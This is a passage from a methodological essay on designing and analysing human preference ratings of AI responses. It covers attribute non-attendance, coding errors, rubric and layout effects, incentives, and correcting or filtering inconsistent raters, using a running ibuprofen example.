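Rodríguez-Entrena and colleagues found that accounting for either kind of non-attendance improved the fit by about the same amount, and that neither approach was clearly better. The groups they inferred from choices separated more cleanly, since farmers in the ignoring group had no significant weight on any attribute. But this is partly circular, because the researchers put farmers in that group when their choices showed little sign of a weight, then estimated the weight from the same choices. Hensher likewise concludes that we can't tell which method is closer to the truth.

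Another option is to treat both people's choices and their answers about what they ignored as imperfect signs of how important each attribute is to them. Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, did this with 237 Australian drivers who each made 16 choices between routes. In their model, each driver has an unobserved importance score for each attribute. A low score makes the driver more likely to say they ignored the attribute and also reduces its weight in their choices. They found both effects. The model has no sharp line between ignoring and considering an attribute, which seems sensible when neither the choices nor the answers can show where that line is.

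### Coding the attributes of AI responses

AI responses don't come with a table of attributes, so before fitting any of these models to people's ratings, someone has to judge which response is more accurate, more complete, clearer and so on. These judgements are called codes, and there are three ways to get them.

- **By experiment.** The researcher plants the difference, so the code is known in advance. This gives the best codes, and the researcher can vary the attributes separately, but every pair takes work to prepare and check.
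- **From separate raters.** People who did not make the overall choices judge one attribute at a time. They should be people who can judge it, such as pharmacists for the accuracy of the ibuprofen answers.
- **From an AI model.** This is cheap enough to cover every pair and many attributes, but the model's mistakes go into the analysis.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the third approach on a large scale. The researchers had 21 AI models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time and with each pair shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million requests. The models also judged which response in each pair was better overall. For each model, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression of its overall choices on its own attribute judgements.

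The regressions predicted about 82% of the overall choices, and each model's weights were very stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers estimated them separately on two halves of the data. But the weights that Chen and colleagues estimated for individual people in PRISM hardly matched from one half of their conversations to the other. A person who makes ten or twenty comparisons provides much less information than an AI model that makes 50,000, so studies of people need latent classes or a similar statistical model that combines information from many raters instead of estimating each rater's weights alone.

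JudgeProfile's regressions measure how much weight each AI model gives an attribute, but they have no class for ignored attributes, so they can't show whether a model ignores one. The study also had seven people rate 23 pairs, most of them chosen because AI models disagreed about them. In those disputed pairs, two people agreed 93% of the time about which response had more of an attribute, but only 58% of the time about which was better overall. This suggests that people can see the same differences and weigh them differently, but the sample is too small and too selective to estimate how common that is.

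Factual accuracy is the attribute that many studies most need to code correctly, but it is much harder to code than some others. When two of the AI models preferred different responses, they agreed 92% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate. If each made mistakes independently and equally often, 64% agreement would mean that each was wrong about accuracy in 23% of those cases. These are the difficult cases, so the error rate over all pairs is probably lower.

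It is also risky to take the codes from the same people whose choices the model is meant to explain, because a rater who prefers answer B may call it more accurate to fit that preference. In JudgeProfile, two AI models agreed about attributes 92% of the time when they preferred the same response and 86% when they didn't. Their overall preferences may have influenced their attribute judgements, but the pairs where they preferred different responses may also have been harder to code.

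### How coding errors can look like ignored attributes

Suppose every rater gives accuracy a weight of 2, but the codes are wrong in a random 20% of pairs. Raters will choose the response coded as more accurate 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of the time, the same as in the first example, where 40% of raters ignored accuracy. In general, an error rate of e reduces an attribute's apparent effect as much as a share 2e of raters ignoring it would.

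The spread of scores can separate some of these explanations but not others:

| What is really happening | Choices that match the codes | Variance over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of raters always ignore accuracy | 73% | 5.1 |
| Every rater ignores accuracy in a random 40% of pairs | 73% | 2.0 |
| Every rater gives accuracy a weight of about 1 | 73% | 2.0 |
| Codes are wrong in a random 20% of pairs, and raters see different pairs | 73% | 2.0 |
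| 40% of raters work on topics where the codes are no better than guesses | 73% | 5.1 |

The second row shows what happens if raters skip different attributes from one choice to the next, as eye tracking suggests many people do. The latent-class model assumes that each rater skips the same attributes in every choice. It would estimate a weight of about 1 and that nobody ignores accuracy, even though raters ignore it in 40% of their choices. Raters may therefore ignore an attribute some of the time even when the estimate of non-attendance is low.

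In the last row, careful raters look exactly like raters who ignore accuracy. This could happen if one group of raters handles all the legal questions and the AI model that supplies the codes is unreliable on legal questions. Assigning topics to raters at random prevents this, provided every rater is qualified to judge every topic.

Having many raters judge the same pairs also helps distinguish ignored attributes from coding errors. Raters who ignore an attribute make choices that don't follow its codes, whereas if a pair is coded wrongly, most raters will go against the code on that pair. In the example, 88% of raters would choose against a wrong code. An expert should check such pairs, because most raters could also have been misled in the same way. Answer B's confident reassurance about ibuprofen, for example, might have this effect.

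If an expert codes a random sample of the pairs, the researcher can estimate the error rate and correct for it:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an observed share of 73% and an error rate of 20%, the corrected share is 88%, which recovers the weight of 2. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to what raters prefer. An AI model that mistakes confident writing for accuracy, as people do, will make errors that match the raters' own, so accuracy will seem to matter more to them than it does.

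Even when attributes are coded perfectly, researchers can't tell from the codes why someone's choices don't follow one of them. To find the reason, they still need a record of what the person read, a debriefing question or a planted error.

### Planning a study that can support the model

Identifying ignored attributes depends as much on the pairs of responses as on the statistical model fitted to the choices. If the more accurate response is also the more complete one in nearly every pair, a rater who cares only about accuracy makes almost the same choices as one who cares only about completeness. No statistical model can then show which attribute each of them ignored. Developers' existing collections of comparisons are likely to have this problem, because better AI models tend to write responses that are better in several ways. Before fitting the statistical model, the researcher should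 count, for every two attributes, the pairs in which they favour different responses, and add planted pairs if there are few.

The differences should also be large enough to matter, because a rater who overlooks a trivial difference in accuracy may still notice a dangerous one. Hensher describes an experiment with 16 survey designs in which people said they ignored more attributes when the options differed less.

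Ten pairs per rater for one attribute is a reasonable target for a first study, given how much the scores overlap in the first example. With 150-word answers, this takes about 15 minutes of reading. With 600-word answers, it takes 52 minutes, and each further attribute tested separately adds another 52. For long answers, it is more realistic to study one or two attributes, or to spread the work over several sessions.

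Researchers can test a study plan before recruiting anyone by simulating it. They generate choices for made-up raters, some of whom ignore accuracy and some of whom give it a small weight, and check whether the model recovers the share of raters in each group. If a simulated study with 100 raters can't distinguish 20% of them ignoring accuracy from none ignoring it, a real study of that size won't either. *Decision heuristic or preference?* used a simulation like this to test its model.

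With the real data, the researcher should fit all four of the models that Hole and colleagues compared, not only the one with a class for ignored attributes. If the estimated share of raters who ignore accuracy is 37% when all other raters have the same weight on accuracy, and 8% when their weights vary, the study should report both figures. The 37% is better described as the share of raters who gave accuracy little or no weight.

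## Changing the task to improve attention and consistency

Researchers can often change the task so that fewer raters skip an attribute. Most changes take extra time or money, and some also alter how much weight raters give each attribute, so the changes need testing too. Researchers have tested layout most thoroughly, in a choice experiment about health.

### Making some attributes equal and colouring the rest

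Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of one survey. Each person chose 21 times between two health states, shown in a table with five attributes such as mobility, pain and anxiety. In the versions with overlap, three of the five attributes were the same in both states, so people had only two differences to weigh. Some versions also used colour, either darker purple for worse health or a background highlighting the rows that differed.

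| Version | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency of choices (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| No overlap, shades of purple | 9.8% | 0.76 |
| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 |
| Overlap, differing rows highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 |
| Overlap, shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.25 |

Consistency here means the size of all the weights relative to the random part of the choice. Overlap combined with highlighting raised consistency by 64% compared with the plain version. For two options as far apart in value as the ibuprofen answers, this increase would raise the share of people choosing the better one from 75% to 86%.

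In a companion paper, *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* (2018), the same researchers estimated how many of the five attributes people took into account. The average was two in the plain version, three with either overlap or colour, and four with both. These estimates come from statistical models of people's choices, so an attribute that people gave little weight may be counted as ignored. The estimates also don't quite match the table, where colour alone did not improve consistency. People who saw overlap never had to weigh more than two differences at once, so they may have attended to four attributes over the whole survey without being able to handle four in a single choice.

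A drawback of overlap is that each choice gives no information about the attributes that are equal. Jonker and colleagues suspect that three equal attributes out of five is more than necessary. Overlap also made people rely less on the first and last rows of the table, which is probably an improvement, but highlighting made them give more weight to severe health problems and less to moderate ones. Sawtooth Software's *How to Level Up Your Next Conjoint Analysis Project* reports that a 2024 study by Chrzan and Yardley also found less random error with overlap, though the company sells software for making such designs.

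### Marking the differences in prose

In prose, the closest equivalent of overlap is to compare responses that differ in only a few ways, such as two drafts of the same answer about ibuprofen. This makes a narrow question easier to answer, but it won't show which of two ordinary responses people prefer when they differ in many ways.

The equivalent of highlighting is to mark the passages that differ. Software can do this for two drafts that share most of their wording. Two separately written answers may not share any sentences, so someone has to find the statements that deal with the same point and mark those. If the false reassurance in answer B is left unmarked, raters may assume they can skip it.

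In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested highlights on the related task of checking summaries of science-fiction stories about 5,000 words long. They planted errors in 50 short pieces of the summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Raters decided whether each piece was true to the story, with either no highlights in the story, highlights chosen by software, or highlights the researchers chose by hand.

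| Highlights | Correct | Agreement (kappa) | Seconds per piece | Seconds per piece, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Highlights saved time at the start but made no difference to accuracy. Raters were correct 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and they judged one specified piece at a time, so they could not overlook it. Highlights may help more when raters would otherwise never reach the important sentence. However, one rater commented that the software's highlights were often a mess when the summary was poor. This is plausible, because software that looks for the passage supporting a claim has nothing to find if the claim is false.

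### Judging a long text in pieces

*LongEval* is better known for having raters judge a long text one piece at a time. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 had people evaluate them. In 37 of those 44, raters judged the whole text at once.

The study compared the two methods on 120 summaries of roughly 200 words, with three raters for each. In the piece-by-piece version, raters said whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. This version reduced the typical spread between raters' scores from 14.0 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

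Some of that fall is arithmetic, since an average of many yes-or-no answers moves around less than a single score out of 100. But there is also evidence from medical answers, which are closer to the running example. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, had six physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. Doctors had written a third of the answers and two AI models had written the rest. Each physician rated half of their answers as a whole and half by judging up to six sentences from each. Agreement, as a kappa, depended heavily on the attribute:

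| Attribute | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Whether it tells the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of summarising the sentence ratings. A physician can usually tell whether a sentence is correct by reading it, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together, and a missing warning leaves no sentence to rate.

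I would not read too much into the figures for correctness, because the physicians found few errors. Their average score from the sentence ratings was about 0.97 out of 1. If two physicians each pass a random 97% of answers, they will agree 94% of the time. The version of kappa used here assumes 50% agreement by chance when there are two possible verdicts, so it comes to 0.88 even though both physicians are choosing at random.

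Averaging over sentences can also hide an important error. If answer B about ibuprofen has 30 sentences and one is false, it scores 97% for accuracy. A study of medical safety should fail an answer that contains any dangerous sentence. Bologna and colleagues used a similar rule in one of their two summaries, counting a whole answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect.

Judging an answer sentence by sentence is slow. Bologna's physicians took 460 seconds per answer this way, compared with 239 seconds for a whole-answer rating. At about 77 seconds per sentence, both ibuprofen answers would take 77 minutes. The physicians were rating three attributes at once, so checking accuracy alone should be quicker.

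Both studies therefore tried judging only a sample. In *LongEval*, scores from half the pieces had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all of them, though the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. Bologna and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between ratings of three sentences and ratings of all six, and rating the three took about as long as rating the whole answer. Some correlation is expected in both studies because the sample is part of the total it is compared with.

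Sampling works for estimating how often a model makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous sentence. A random sample of three sentences out of 30 will include B's false statement only 10% of the time. If three raters each judge a different random half, at least one will see it 88% of the time. But raters who don't see it won't lower B's score for it, so averaging the scores will hide the problem.

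### Rubrics and separate questions

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points for each, and a checklist is the simplest kind. A rubric should stop raters from forgetting an attribute, but it is less clear whether it improves their overall judgements.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. One model wrote three pieces for each task, each at a different intended level of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three pieces with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. Pairwise choices favoured the piece intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

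Rubrics may look worse here partly because the better pieces tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which piece was longer and estimated that about 66% of the above-chance preference for better work was associated with length. If that applies to all the comparisons, removing the part associated with length would leave the better piece winning about 56% of the time, hardly more than with the rubric. This adjustment may be unfair, since a legal analysis can be longer because it covers more.

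*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, points out that the researchers' prompts also raised or lowered every quality together. In the ibuprofen answers, by contrast, A is more accurate and B is clearer. Separate questions should be most useful in that case, which *JudgmentBench* doesn't test. *SoK* lists comparisons that include a reason for each criterion as untested.

People can judge responses much less accurately with a bad rubric than with a good one. In *RubricBench* (2026), people comparing pairs of responses were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by an AI model. Guessing would give 50%. Everyone in the experiment had a rubric, so it doesn't show that the human-written ones helped.

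A rubric needs to do more than make judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics raised agreement among AI judges without bringing them closer to people's judgements. It also describes research on AI graders in which examples, context and a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while complicated rubrics hurt. People may respond differently, but a short list of criteria with an example for each is a sensible place to start. An open question at the end, such as "Did anything else affect your choice?", lets people report anything the list left out.

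The scores also have to be combined, and adding them up means choosing equal weights. With the scores invented for the ibuprofen answers, A gets 9 + 7 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 32 and B gets 5 + 6 + 8 + 6 + 7 = 32. An unweighted rubric therefore produces a tie, although raters with the weights in the original example would choose A 75% of the time.

### When a general impression colours every score

Someone who likes a response may score it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Asking five questions therefore doesn't guarantee five separate judgements.

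Labels saying who wrote a text can change how people rate it. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems about two-thirds of a point higher, averaged across fourteen ratings, when told that named poets rather than an AI program had written them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that labelling advice as human-written raised its average score for overall quality from 3.60 to 3.91 and for emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41. Part of the empathy difference may be deliberate, since people may doubt that a program can feel anything. But it is hard to see why a label should change so many different judgements of a poem.

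Something similar may have happened in *CQA-Eval*. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness, those written by doctors scored 0.78 and those written by AI models scored 0.92 and 0.93. When the physicians rated individual sentences instead, the score for the doctors' answers rose to 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suggest that the physicians had marked the doctors' answers down for being short, and that rating one sentence at a time made this harder to do.

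With the ibuprofen answers, a rater who likes B's headings might give it a higher score for accuracy. The most thorough remedy is to have different people judge accuracy and clarity, and to show the people judging accuracy plain text without headings, but each extra group has to read the pair again. A quicker option is to ask raters to point to the sentence behind each accuracy score. I don't know of a test of this, but it should at least make it harder to base an accuracy score on formatting.

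### Comprehension questions, practice and breaks

Researchers can also tell raters to expect a question about each text, which gives them a reason to read to the end. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, did this with 215 people who compared medical conversations between two AI models. Each person read four conversations, answered a comprehension question on each, and made two comparisons, with six questions about specific attributes and one about overall preference. Participants earned £2.75 and took 13 minutes on average. The researchers excluded only two people for failing more than one comprehension question.

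The low failure rate could mean that people read carefully or that the questions were easy. Redgate and colleagues had no comparison group that did the task without the questions, so the study can't show whether the questions improved attention. A good question about a long answer should require something from the later part, be hard to guess from general knowledge, and appear after the text has gone from the screen. The part it asks about should also vary, because raters who know that questions always come from the last paragraph may read only that.

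A comprehension question can also reveal the difference that raters are meant to notice. For example, asking what answer A says about regular ibuprofen use points them to the sentence that separates the two answers. Asking about another detail near the end avoids this. A correct reply wouldn't prove that the rater noticed the warning, but the question encourages them to read that far.

Training with feedback means showing raters the correct choice after a practice pair and explaining it. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots in which physicians had to explain large disagreements, then gave them a codebook with definitions and examples. Every physician had this preparation, so we can't tell how much it helped. To find out, a researcher could give all raters the same practice pairs but show the explanations to only half the raters. The test pairs should contain a different kind of error from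 the practice pairs.

There is better evidence that people need a few tries to get used to a task. In the versions of the Dutch health survey without overlap, people's first three choices were about 20% less consistent than their average. Two or three practice pairs that don't count would be a quick precaution.

Jonker and colleagues also broke up the repetition by asking a few background questions after the seventh and fourteenth choices, and saw no sign of fatigue in any version. Everyone got these breaks, so again there is no comparison group to show whether they helped. For long answers, session length should be based on reading time anyway.

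### Paying for careful work

People pay more attention when their choices have consequences. Wedel and colleagues cite eye-tracking research by Yang, Toubia and de Jong in which people used up to 20% more of the attribute information when they knew they might actually receive one of the options they chose. As the chance of receiving one increased, they also became more sensitive to price and less interested in novelty. The incentive therefore changed their measured preferences, probably for the better, as well as how much they read.

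This is different from a bonus for accuracy. The equivalent for AI responses would be to have people bring their own questions and keep the answer they choose. A bonus for getting planted pairs right may make raters check facts, but it has to be large. Suppose raters earn £12 an hour, one pair in ten is planted, and two minutes of checking raises the chance of being right from 50% to 90%. Those two minutes are worth 40p to the rater. Since the bonus is available on only a tenth of pairs, and checking makes the difference on 40% of those, it has to be:

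£0.40 / (0.1 × 0.4) = £10 per planted pair

A simpler change is to pay raters for the time that checking takes. They should never earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority, because if most raters overlook the false statement about ibuprofen, the bonus rewards the others for overlooking it too.

### Experts and AI assistance

Experts can judge things that other raters can't, but long answers are still hard for them to rate. When medical annotators compared answers one criterion at a time in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), their agreement was slight to fair in two batches and lower in the other two. Experts should also have a reference source, since relying on memory may be why the medical professionals in Cecil and Freedman's study did worse than the other raters.

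Experts are also expensive. Bologna and colleagues paid physicians $25 an hour, and Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000. It makes sense to have experts judge accuracy and other people judge tone.

Showing raters an AI's criticisms might help them a lot with checking, since GPT-5 caught far more errors than Cecil and Freedman's first raters did. But it could also lead them to accept bad criticisms. In *RubricBench*, people who followed a model's rubrics did only a little better than guessing, and a written criticism may be even more persuasive than a rubric because it sounds like a reason.

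It is safest for raters to submit a choice before they see the AI's comments, then decide whether to change it. Keeping both choices shows how often the comments correct raters and how often they mislead them. Measuring how often they mislead raters requires some comments that are known to be wrong. If comments correct 40% of mistaken choices but overturn 10% of correct ones, raters who start at 50% accuracy rise to 65%, while raters who start at 90% fall to 85%. The same comments can therefore make beginners more accurate and experts less accurate.

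### Can a study force people to care?

One objection to all of this is that asking raters about tone in a medical answer makes them consider it even if nobody cares about it, so the study measures an effect of its own question.

Redgate's raters often disliked wordy or very emotional responses even when they rated them as more empathetic. A developer who treated the empathy scores as a measure of what people want would make the model worse. Conlon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, found a related problem: experiments that give different groups different information about the same thing tend to get the direction of people's preferences right but can be badly wrong about the size. Conlon's solution is to run parallel experiments and assume that the information draws the same amount of attention in each, an assumption researchers can test.

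Whether a study should direct raters' attention depends on its purpose. A study of whether answers meet a medical standard should require raters to check drug interactions, even if they find this boring. A study meant to predict which answers people will choose in everyday use should resemble everyday use, with no marked passages and no questions before the choice.

The goal of many studies is to learn which response people would prefer if they understood both. Someone who misses a false statement in one response hasn't decided that accuracy is unimportant. For these studies, the best approach is to ask people for their preference twice, once after ordinary reading and once after checking the facts.

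### The ibuprofen comparison, redesigned

The original task took 7.2 minutes: 5.2 for reading, two for checking, and a single overall rating at the end. This version collects both preferences and asks about each attribute:

| Screen | What the rater sees and does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the question and answer A | 2.7 |
| 2 | Reads answer B | 2.5 |
| 3 | Sees both answers side by side. "Which would you rather have received?" The rater can't change this choice later. | 0.5 |
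| 4 | Answers one question about a detail near the end of each answer, with the text hidden | 0.6 |
| 5 | Sees the two statements about regular use, marked in the full answers, with a page from a medicines reference. "Do these disagree? Which one does the reference support?" | 1.7 |
| 6 | "Which answer is more complete? Which is clearer? Which has the better length? Which has the better tone?" | 0.7 |
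| 7 | "Which answer would you choose now?" | 0.3 |
| | **Total** | **9.0** |

The reading times assume 240 words a minute, as before. The other times are guesses that a pilot should correct. A 45-minute session fits one practice pair with feedback and four real pairs, compared with six pairs under the old design. Half the raters should see answer B first.

To prepare screen 5, an AI model can list the statements on which the answers disagree, and a pharmacist can check the list and choose the reference. The pharmacist should also read some pairs of answers in full to catch conflicts the model missed, which raters would otherwise not see on screen 5.

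The screens also help explain why a rater chose B. A rater who fails the question on screen 4 may not have read to the end. One who says that the reference supports B has misjudged the facts. A rater who correctly says that the reference supports A but still chooses B on screen 7 probably cares more about something other than factual accuracy, at least in this case.

Raters will soon learn that a fact check follows every choice and start reading more carefully, so their first real pair is the best guide to how they ordinarily choose. If the practice pair includes a fact check, they may already be reading more carefully by then, and a separate group that does only screens 1 to 3 would be a better guide. Some people may also repeat their first choice when they reach screen 7, to seem consistent. To test for this, the researcher can have a random group skip the question on screen 3 and see whether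 more of them choose A at the end than raters who answered it.

A study of everyday preferences alone can drop screens 4, 5 and 7, which cuts the time to 6.4 minutes per pair and leaves room for seven pairs. In a study of accuracy alone, pharmacists can read both answers in plain text and go straight to the fact check, taking about 6.9 minutes per pair.

Before adopting the full version, it is worth randomly assigning raters to the old and new designs and comparing their choices on planted pairs. Raters complete a third fewer pairs per session under the new design, which is a real drawback. But if half the raters overlook accuracy under the old design and none do under the new one, the share choosing A rises from 52% to 75%, and the majority of three independent raters will be right 84% of the time instead of 53%.

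## Deciding what to do with ratings that missed an attribute

A better design helps the next study, but researchers often discover that raters missed something only after paying for the ratings. What they should do then depends on what went wrong and what the ratings are for:

| What the study found | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters ignored an attribute they don't value, and the study is about preferences | Keep the ratings |
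| Most raters missed a difference that the study needs to measure | Collect a separate judgement of it, and until then claim nothing about it |
| A few raters answered without reading | Drop them, and report the results with and without them |
| Raters often change their choice when they see a pair again | Correct the estimates for random error |
| Some raters ignored an attribute, and the study estimates how much people value it | Model the non-attendance |
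| Choices follow the wording or the order of the responses | Fix the task and collect new ratings |

If nobody noticed the false statement about ibuprofen, dropping raters or adjusting their choices can't reveal it. Only a new judgement can.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings by how much they reveal about what a rater values, and suggest a different treatment for each kind:

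| Kind of response | What happened | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects confusion or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
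| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it, and keep real differences between raters |

Four proposed tests measure a rater's consistency. A researcher can show the rater the same item later, change the wording but not the meaning, swap the order of the responses, or compare the rater's answers to different items about the same value. These tests can't detect a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" in a way the researcher didn't intend.

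### Scoring inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations described earlier, for pairs of similar prompts from the same participant. They counted a pair's ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683. But only 44 of the 136 involved the same response from the same model to the same prompt. In many of the others, the responses differed, which could justify different scores.

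The researchers classified the 44 cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

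These figures describe 44 conflicts, not ratings in general. The classification also depends on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so a large change in a greeting's score counted as a non-attitude almost by definition. But the participant may have scored the greeting relative to other models' replies to the same prompt.

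In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, both prompts asked for essentially the same thing, yet 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but the milder one scored at least 15 points higher in 7.9% of the paired scores.

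In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The average scores for these two prompts also differed by 15 points. The wording could have affected the ratings, or raters may have seen a real difference that the researcher who judged the prompts equivalent did not.

To score each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure. They had AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated:

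inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, so a high ratio may reflect careful distinctions. Suppose one rater gives five privacy prompts 80 points each, while another gives them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The first rater's ratio is 0. The second rater's scores have a variance of 450, so if random groups of that rater's scores have a variance of 600, the ratio is 0.75. The second rater looks less reliable by this measure, even if the prompts differ as much as those scores suggest.

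### What filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. The second figure overstates the effect of filtering because it is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters (13.19 points). If both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

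The reversals come from simulations in which five raters judged each prompt. Groups of consistent raters reversed the majority for 17 prompts, and groups of inconsistent raters reversed it for 11, compared with groups drawn from all raters. If the 18.6% combines both counts, dropping only the inconsistent raters reversed fewer majorities than that figure suggests. The comparison also needs a baseline, because dropping a random half of the raters would change some close decisions.

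Reversing a judgement doesn't necessarily correct it. The more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful, but the dataset has no correct answers to check their ratings against. The inconsistency ratio could also produce part of this pattern, as in the privacy example, where the rater who made finer distinctions also gave a lower average score. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency would improve a reward model.

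Their results also suggest that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the rater. In their model of the PluriHarms ratings, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between raters for about a tenth. Dropping a rater for inconsistency on one theme may therefore discard good judgements on another.

### Weak preferences

One objection to filtering is that variable choices may reflect a weak but real preference. Someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts measurably leans toward A, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference.

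Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they reply that a model of random choice can't separate a weak preference from no preference, or from choices that follow something irrelevant, such as which response came first. Swapping the order of the responses can identify the last case. A rater who leans towards response A will choose it about 75% of the time in either position, while a rater who follows the order will choose it only when it comes first.

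Distinguishing a weak preference from none is harder. A rater who favors one response 75% of the time will repeat the same choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who guesses. Telling these two raters apart reliably would take more than 120 repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look the same in the data. The distinction justifies testing for order and wording effects, but inconsistency alone is a poor reason to exclude a rater.

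### How dropping raters can bias the results

Giving inconsistent raters less weight is a milder step than dropping them. In training, the developer multiplies each rater's contribution to the reward model's error by a reliability score, so unreliable raters influence the model less. Both methods need an accurate reliability score for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but even with 20, a rater whose true self-consistency is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. Reading those 20 repeats would take 104 minutes if the answers were as long as the ibuprofen pair.

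Filtering by consistency can also keep the wrong raters. Suppose half the raters read both ibuprofen answers and choose A 75% of the time, while the other half look only at the formatting and always choose B. Overall, 38% of choices favour A. When shown the same pair twice, the raters who read the answers make the same choice 63% of the time, and the others do so 100% of the time. Dropping the less consistent half therefore removes everyone who read the warning, and A's share falls to zero.

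Removing raters who fail a check can change a study's result, because they may also differ in background from those who pass. In political choice experiments, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues often found lower self-consistency among younger, non-white and male respondents (*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, 2026). Suppose a study has 100 younger and 100 older raters, and 70% of the younger ones and 35% of the older ones prefer a friendlier answer, or 52.5% overall. If a filter removes 40 younger and 10 older raters at random within each group, the share falls to (42 + 31.5) / 150 = 49%, which reverses the majority.

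Weighting the two age groups equally would restore the original result here, but it wouldn't help if the people who failed had different tastes from others of the same age. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background hardly predicted inconsistency, perhaps because they used a different measure and had only 97 raters in that analysis. Their consistent and inconsistent raters still disagreed about harm. A filtered sample can therefore match the original sample in age and sex and still produce a different result.

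It is safer to drop raters only when there is direct evidence that they didn't do the task, such as a choice submitted before they could have read either response. Researchers should set the rule for dropping raters before looking at the results, recruit replacements from the same groups, and report the results with and without the dropped raters.

### Correcting for random error

When raters choose inconsistently but without a common bias, researchers can correct the overall estimate without excluding anyone. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published choice experiments. After five choices, each person saw the first choice again with the options' positions swapped, and on average people picked the same option 77% of the time.

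The calculation is the one used earlier for coding errors, with the error rate estimated from self-consistency. It applies to choices between two options without ties, and assumes that everyone has a definite preference in each pair and that errors are independent of each other and of what people prefer:

corrected share = 0.5 + (observed share − 0.5) / √(2 × self-consistency − 1)

Suppose raters choose the more accurate response in 65% of comparisons, and make the same choice in 75% of repeats. That implies an error rate of about 15%. The corrected share is:

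0.5 + 0.15 / √0.5 ≈ 0.71

So an estimated 71% of preferences favour the more accurate response. With only 84 independent repeats, uncertainty about self-consistency alone gives a range of roughly 68% to 77%, and uncertainty in the 65% would widen it. A free R package described in R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* does these calculations for choice experiments.

The correction always moves a share away from 50%, so it can't reverse the majority, but it can change comparisons between groups. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 64% of older raters choose A, and self-consistency is 66% for the younger group and 82% for the older group. Both corrected shares are about 68%, so the apparent age difference comes entirely from how consistently the two groups choose.

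Clayton and colleagues calculated thousands of such group differences from their eight experiments. The correction widened about 82% of them, narrowed 12% and reversed 5%. In one experiment, women and men had seemed to differ by four percentage points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without permission. After the correction, the difference was half a point and no longer statistically significant.

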